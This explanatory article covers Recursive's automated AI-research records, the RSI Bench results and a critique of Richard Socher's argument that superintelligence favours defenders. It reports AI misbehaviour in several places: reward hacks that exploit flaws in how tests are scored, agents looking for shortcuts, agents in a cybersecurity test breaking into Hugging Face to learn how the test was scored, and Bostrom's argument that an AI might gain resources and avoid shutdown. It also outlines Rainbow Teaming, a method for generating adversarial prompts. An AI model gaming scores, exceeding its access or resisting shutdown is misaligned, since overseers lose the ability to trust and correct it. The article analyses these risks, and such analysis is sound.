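One target was NanoChat Autoresearch, a public test by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The task is to train the best small language model in five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU). The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not seen. A model that predicts text well needs fewer bits, so lower scores are better.

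One of the biggest gains came from giving the model a better memory for short stretches of text. The new version looks up each pair or triple of neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) in a table of learned vectors, then feeds these vectors into the main network through gates that control their influence. This gives the network some information about common word combinations from the start, so it doesn't have to work it all out from single tokens. Socher cited this change as evidence that the system does more than adjust settings.

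The other two targets were NanoGPT Speedrun, a race to train a small model to a fixed level of performance, and SOL-ExecBench, a test of GPU kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one kind of calculation on a GPU. Recursive reported new records on all three.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Bits per byte after five minutes of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
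| NanoGPT Speedrun | Seconds of training needed (lower is better) | 79.7 | 77.5 |
| SOL-ExecBench | Average score on 235 kernels (1 is the estimated hardware limit) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The first two gains are both about 2.8%. On the third test, the system closed 18% of the remaining gap to the hardware limit. These were strong records. Dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents had worked together on the NanoChat record. The speedrun had started in 2024 from a program that took 45 minutes, so the last 2.2 seconds saved are a small part of the total progress, though they came when easy improvements were scarce.

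### Checking for false gains

An automated researcher tries a very large number of changes, and some will seem to help when they don't. A reward hack raises the score without doing the task better, for example by exploiting a flaw in how the test measures time. A useless change can also score well by chance, because training starts from random numbers and the same program can do slightly better on one run than on the next. If a system tries a thousand useless changes and keeps the one with the highest score, it will probably keep one that got lucky.

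Recursive's system checks for both problems before it accepts an improvement. The company also checked the best community entry on NanoChat, removing minor reward hacks and averaging the entry's score over ten random starts, which gave the 0.9372 in the table. Socher said his team worked with Nvidia, which runs the kernel benchmark, to rule out reward hacks in the kernels. Nvidia knows its own chips well, but it is also an investor in Recursive.

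In another test, the system started from a plain transformer instead of Karpathy's already tuned program and lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, again slightly better than the community's best. Recursive acknowledged that this does not prove the system discovered every technique itself, because its language models may have learned many of them from public sources.

### Why this is not yet self-improvement

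Socher said in his July talk that in true recursive self-improvement (RSI), an AI recognises its own shortcomings, has access to every part of itself, from its first training to the software around it, and updates all of this in its next version. He said that using such a system to improve a small separate model is "an important milestone, but it's not actual RSI".

In the June experiments, the small language model improved, but the system doing the research stayed the same. Faster kernels might help that system by letting it run more experiments for the same money, but the training tricks are less certain to help. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 leading models on a version of the NanoGPT race in 153 runs, some lasting eight days. The company doubted that methods found in such races would necessarily work at larger scale or be useful in real training.

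Even a system that improves itself may not speed up for long. Suppose the first round makes it 10% better at research. If every later round also adds 10%, it will be about 2.6 times as good after ten rounds. If each round adds only half as much as the one before, the total gain will never go much above 21%. The case for Recursive depends on which is closer to the truth, and the June results cannot settle this because they do not measure how one round affects the next. In the Amazon announcement, Socher predicted that his system's advantage "will compound", a stronger claim than his talk supports.

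A broader test appeared on 2 December 2026. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, describe 45 tasks from ten areas of AI development, which about 60 researchers helped to create for Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI. An AI agent receives a working program and up to 12 hours on a powerful GPU, or the equivalent, to improve it. The benchmark then scores the agent's submission on a hidden test:

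score = 100 × (result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

If the original program solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of a possible 89 percentage points and scores 71. A submission worse than the original gets a negative score. Each of the 13 models had three attempts at every task.

The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. No model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. Agents often stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts. Yi and Gosai concluded that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet". Yuandong Tian, a co-founder of Recursive, was one of the project's senior advisers.

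A score of 100 stands for a theoretical best that may be impossible to reach. For some tasks it means zero loss, or perfect prediction, and nobody can predict every word of a text. On that scale, Recursive's record on NanoChat would close only 2.8% of the gap, and its improvement on the plain transformer would close 12%. Useful research can therefore get a low score in pre-training. Yi and Gosai also give no score for human researchers, so the results don't show how far the agents are from replacing them.

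RSI Bench and Recursive's results are compatible. Recursive's system ran many experiments over a day or more on problems with quick, clear feedback, while RSI Bench gave single agents less time on a wider range of work. AI can already improve parts of the process that builds it, but it is far from being good at every part. It is also improving quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored almost five points more than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released about a month earlier.

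## Socher's case against AI doom, and the replies to it

Socher used to dismiss the idea of a dangerous superintelligence. While at Salesforce, he wrote in Fortune that "no credible research" supported doomsday scenarios, and he accused Elon Musk of taking advantage of public confusion about AI (*Fear of an AI Apocalypse Is Distracting Us From the Real Task*, 2018). In January 2019, he wrote on the World Economic Forum's website that a superintelligence "going rogue" was "science fiction" (*AI isn’t dangerous, but human bias is*).

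Socher thought the real problem was bias. He gave the example of a bank that had lent little to women and minorities. A model trained on its records might treat them as bad risks. Deleting race and sex from the records might not help if postcodes stayed in, because postcodes in the United States often indicate race.

Socher's warning about bias was sound, but his claim about research was too strong even then. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had argued in 2014 that AI could cause a catastrophe. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities, described how AI could do unintended harm. Both were serious work, though neither proved that a catastrophe was likely.

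Socher now expects superintelligence and is trying to build it, so he needs a different argument for why it would be safe. Michael Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, is closer to Socher's old view. He called superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026).

### The Eureka Machine

In *The Eureka Machine*, published on 22 September 2026, Socher argues that AI will produce "a century's worth of breakthroughs in just the next decade". He thinks science is slowing because each expert knows a narrower field, and that AI can connect the fields again. He expects superintelligence to keep improving itself until it reaches theoretical limits.

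In his July talk on Recursive's research, Socher said such a machine needs four things: existing knowledge, measurements, simulations, and laboratories for real experiments. A large group of AI agents would work with all four. The laboratories are likely to be the slowest part. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, instant thinking would only double its speed. A tenfold gain requires experiments to take no more than a tenth of the original time, unless simulations replace them or many more projects run in parallel.

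Socher also describes intelligence in the book as a volume in a space with many dimensions. He told Thought Economics that these include language, vision, movement, social coordination and metacognition (the ability to think about one's own thinking). No single dimension is sufficient for intelligence, and none is necessary, since a blind person can be intelligent and so can a system without a body. This is a sensible way to describe machines that are far better than people at some things and worse at others. It doesn't give a point at which a system becomes superintelligent, and Socher said he didn't know if there was one.

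According to the publisher's page, which quotes only praise, Publishers Weekly gave the book a starred review and Kirkus Reviews called it "remarkably astute and straightforward". Several of the other endorsements on the page are from people with ties to Socher: Manning, his thesis adviser; Norvig, who advises Recursive; and Benioff, who bought his first company.

Socher calls his general outlook "constructive optimism". He thinks technology offers the best solution to most problems, though he told Thought Economics that the transitions can be painful and that people who lose work need social support.

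### The "AI Safety Paradox"

Socher makes his main argument about catastrophe in *AI Safety Paradox*, a short essay on his website. He argues that superintelligence will help defenders more than attackers in biological and cyber warfare. The essay is undated, but it links to an earlier post about the price of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and Socher discussed the essay in the 2026 interview.

Attackers usually seem to have the advantage because they need only one attack vector, a particular way of harming a system such as a software flaw or a type of virus. Defenders have to deal with all of them. Socher assumes that the number of vectors is large but finite and that the cost of finding and closing one depends mostly on the cost of intelligence, which is falling. The number a defender can close is then

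N = B/c

where B is the defender's budget and c is the cost per vector. As c falls towards zero, N rises until it reaches the total number of vectors, V. After that the attacker has nothing left to use. The cost does not actually have to reach zero, only B/V.

Socher puts V at about 40,000 for viruses. As an illustration, if a defence against each virus cost $1 million, defending against all of them would cost $40 billion. If AI cut the cost per virus to $10,000, the total would be $400 million, which many governments could afford.

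He adds that defenders usually have more money than attackers, because the world spends more on stopping deadly viruses than on making them. An attack may still be cheaper than a defence, but he thinks this stops mattering once both cost almost nothing. He also favours open-source AI, since defenders who have the same AI as attackers can predict what attackers will try.

Socher says the argument fails if attackers' costs fall massively while defenders' costs do not, or if the number of vectors is infinite.

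In the interview he applied this to what he considers the strongest case for doom, in which a virus infects everyone unnoticed and then kills them all at once. He said that anyone with AI good enough to design such a virus could use the same AI to design a vaccine against every virus of that kind. His interviewer summed this up as many superintelligences pushing P(doom), the estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, towards zero.

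Socher runs a company that aims to build superintelligence, so he would gain financially if investors and governments accepted this conclusion. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it does not make the argument wrong. Socher asked for "well reasoned arguments" against the essay, but nobody seems to have published a reply, so the objections below are general ones.

### Before every gap is closed

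The formula describes the end of the process, when the defender has closed every vector. Until then, cheaper intelligence also helps the attacker.

Suppose a defender has $10 billion, an attacker has $10 million, and there are 40,000 attack vectors. Each vector costs the same to attack as to close, and the attacker tries vectors at random without knowing which are closed. These numbers are also illustrative.

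| Cost per vector | Vectors closed | Attacker's attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 500 | 0 | 0% |
| $10 million | 1,000 | 1 | 97.5% |
| $1 million | 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |
| $300,000 | 33,333 | 33 | 99.8% |
| $260,000 | 38,461 | 38 | 77% |
| $250,000 | 40,000 | 40 | 0% |

At $20 million the attacker can't afford a single attempt, and at $250,000 the defender has closed every vector. Over most of the range in between, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. Even when the defender has closed 96% of the vectors, an attacker with a thousandth of the defender's money still succeeds about three times in four. To avoid this dangerous period altogether, the defender needs V times the attacker's budget, or $400 billion in this example. Socher's assumption that defenders have more money is therefore much too weak.

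The real odds should be better than those in the table, because defenders would start with the most dangerous vectors and many attacks fail for practical reasons. And $400 billion is far less than Covid-19 cost the world economy. But Socher needs an argument that people will get through this period safely, and the essay doesn't have one.

### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Socher's cost c covers both finding a weakness and removing it. AI may make finding weaknesses almost free, but removing them often involves physical work that doesn't get cheaper at the same rate. If c has a minimum, N can't exceed the budget divided by that minimum, however cheap intelligence becomes.

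A vaccine designed on a computer, for example, still has to be tested, manufactured and given to people. Giving eight billion people one dose each of 40,000 different vaccines would take 320 trillion doses. An attacker also has to do laboratory work, but needs to make and release only one virus. This imbalance comes close to Socher's own first condition for failure.

His best response is that one defence can block many attack vectors. A vaccine might protect against a whole family of viruses, and better masks and cleaner indoor air would help against most airborne viruses, including unknown ones. Such defences would make the number of viruses matter much less, but they would have to be in place before an attack.

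The argument works better for software, because copying a fix costs almost nothing, though installing it can be slow. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* that each had found, while testing unreleased models, mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

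This is partly what Socher predicted. Developers used advanced AI to attack systems that people rely on, and as far as anyone knows, they found the weaknesses before criminals did. But the two companies don't plan to finish their own switch to the newer standards until the first half of 2027, and organisations with older equipment will probably take longer. The switch also can't protect encrypted data that someone has already copied and may be able to read later.

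The case does not support his point about open source. The companies had time to warn the government because the models were unreleased. If everyone had had the same models, attackers could have found the weaknesses just as early and would not have needed to replace anything.

### Is the number of attack vectors fixed?

The figure of 40,000 viruses comes from an AI agent on You.com, Socher's search service. Published estimates vary widely. *The Global Virome Project* (Carroll et al., 2018) estimated that 631,000 to 827,000 undiscovered viruses in mammals and birds could infect people, while *Climate change increases cross-species viral transmission risk* (Carlson et al., 2022) put the number of virus species able to infect people at 10,000 or more.

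A larger number would not defeat Socher's argument, because even 827,000 defences at $10,000 each would cost about $8.3 billion. A more serious problem is that these counts cover natural viruses, while his argument is about designed ones. It is also unclear what counts as one vector, because a virus can mutate until an existing vaccine no longer works well against it.

In computing, the number of attack vectors changes, because new programs contain new flaws and so do some fixes. In another post on his website, Socher predicts that people will respond to cheaper AI by using more of it and automating more work. If so, there will be more software to attack. If the cost of closing a vector fell from $1 million to $10,000 but the number of vectors rose from 40,000 to four million, the total cost of defence would still be $40 billion.

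Scientific discoveries can add vectors too. Nielsen (2024) writes that a deeper understanding of the world leads to technologies with more power "to both improve and damage the world". Socher hopes to speed up science about tenfold, so he should expect new kinds of weapons as well as new defences. A finite number of vectors supports his argument only if defenders can close them faster than new ones appear and can tell when they have found them all. Mathematical proof can rule out whole classes of flaws in some software, but nothing comparable exists for the human body.

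### Who has the money and the AI?

Defenders together have more money than attackers, but they don't share one budget. A small hospital may have less to spend on computer security than the criminals who attack it. When owners can't protect their own systems, someone else has to. Governments can help by paying for shared defences, and software companies can fix a flaw for all their customers at once.

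Access to AI is also uneven. If the best models are private, most defenders must wait for the developers to offer help. Open-source models solve that problem, but attackers get them too, and anyone who can modify a model can more easily remove its safeguards. Socher is right that defenders are worse off if only attackers have good AI, but defenders with equal access can still do worse when they have more work to do. Giving trusted defenders the strongest models first would suit his argument better than releasing them to everyone immediately.

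### If the AI has harmful goals

So far the attackers have been people, and the defenders' AI has done what the defenders wanted. Many people who worry about superintelligence are more concerned that the AI itself would have harmful goals.

Socher had three replies to this in the Thought Economics interview:

- It is unclear why more intelligence would make an AI want to kill people.
- A very intelligent AI would know that it needs people to maintain its servers.
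- The best-known story of an AI catastrophe, in which an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity, combines superintelligence with "super stupidity". Such an AI would realise that nobody was left to buy the paperclips.

The usual answer to the first argument is that an AI could harm people without wanting them dead. Bostrom argued that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. For example, a chess program that tries to lose can be as skilled as one that tries to win. He also argued that many goals give an AI reasons to gain resources and avoid being switched off, because both help it achieve those goals. The AI could then harm people because they control the resources or the switch.

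The paperclip reply misses this point because the AI in the story wants paperclips, not sales, and can know that nobody will buy them. Recursive faces a mild version of the same problem when it checks for reward hacks. A program that exploits a flaw in a speed test isn't stupid, because it gets the high score that its training or instructions favoured, even though the researchers wanted something else.

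Socher's own definition of intelligence also makes the combination he finds strange easier to imagine. If intelligence has separate dimensions, a system can be brilliant at biology and poor at judging what people want. *The Problem*, which argues at length that superintelligence is dangerous, predicts "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" in weaker AIs.

The reply about servers is stronger for now, because AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs. But it would weaken as robots improved, and AI that speeds up all of science would presumably speed up robotics. An AI could also need some people's work without needing everyone, or without leaving people in charge.

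None of this means that catastrophe is likely. An AI could have any goal, but that doesn't mean every goal is equally probable, and developers train their models on human writing and try to make them helpful. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined Bostrom's claims about resources and shutdown and found gaps in the reasoning. Salib reports in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* that Gallow found "grains of truth" in the claims but thought the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome was vastly overstated.

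AI systems can already do serious harm that nobody asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, and that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Having many superintelligences would help if some were reliable and could stop the others, but it would help less if they all shared a fault, which is possible when companies use similar data and training methods. Socher gives good reasons to doubt that superintelligence would automatically want to kill everyone. To justify a P(doom) close to zero, he would also need reasons to think developers can give it safe goals and verify that they have done so.

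### Jeff Clune and Recursive's position on safety

Clune, one of Socher's co-founders, is much more worried. He writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that there are "tremendous risks" and that he has lost sleep over them. He co-authored a 2024 paper in *Science* calling for more work on AI safety. He has also written about the particular risks of open-ended algorithms, the kind Recursive wants to use, which can produce results their designers didn't expect.

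Clune works on self-improving AI anyway because he thinks the benefits, such as curing diseases and ending poverty, will probably outweigh the risks. He also thinks someone will inevitably build it, so people who care about safety should take part. This second reason is incomplete, because even if self-improving AI is inevitable, its timing may not be, and another well-funded company could push competitors to move faster. Whether Recursive makes the outcome safer depends on what it does differently from its competitors.

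Clune's third reason is that the same methods can make AI safer. He cites Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method that people now at Recursive worked on. It uses one language model to write prompts that might make another behave badly. It sorts the prompts by type of harm and style of attack, keeps the most effective one of each kind, and varies these to produce more. Developers can then train the second model to resist these prompts.

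This is a small working version of Socher's idea that defenders should use AI to attack themselves first. It has the same limit, because finding many weaknesses doesn't show that none are left. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) warns that AI safety "will not be solved on its own", and that automated AI scientists won't solve it either.

Recursive said at its launch that safety would remain a core priority, according to Pulse 2.0's *Recursive*. Clune writes that the company will prioritise safety and alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and will expand this work "as needed" as its systems become more powerful. He doesn't say what test result would make the company slow down or stop, or whether anyone outside it would check.

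Those details matter more for Recursive than for most AI companies. GV, one of its lead investors, says in *Recursive Superintelligence* that the company's system learns to write its own benchmarks and rewrite its own code. If the system also helps decide what counts as an improvement, people need separate tests that it can't change. The company's published checks for reward hacks and lucky results are useful for testing whether a performance gain is real, but they don't test whether a more capable system is safe.
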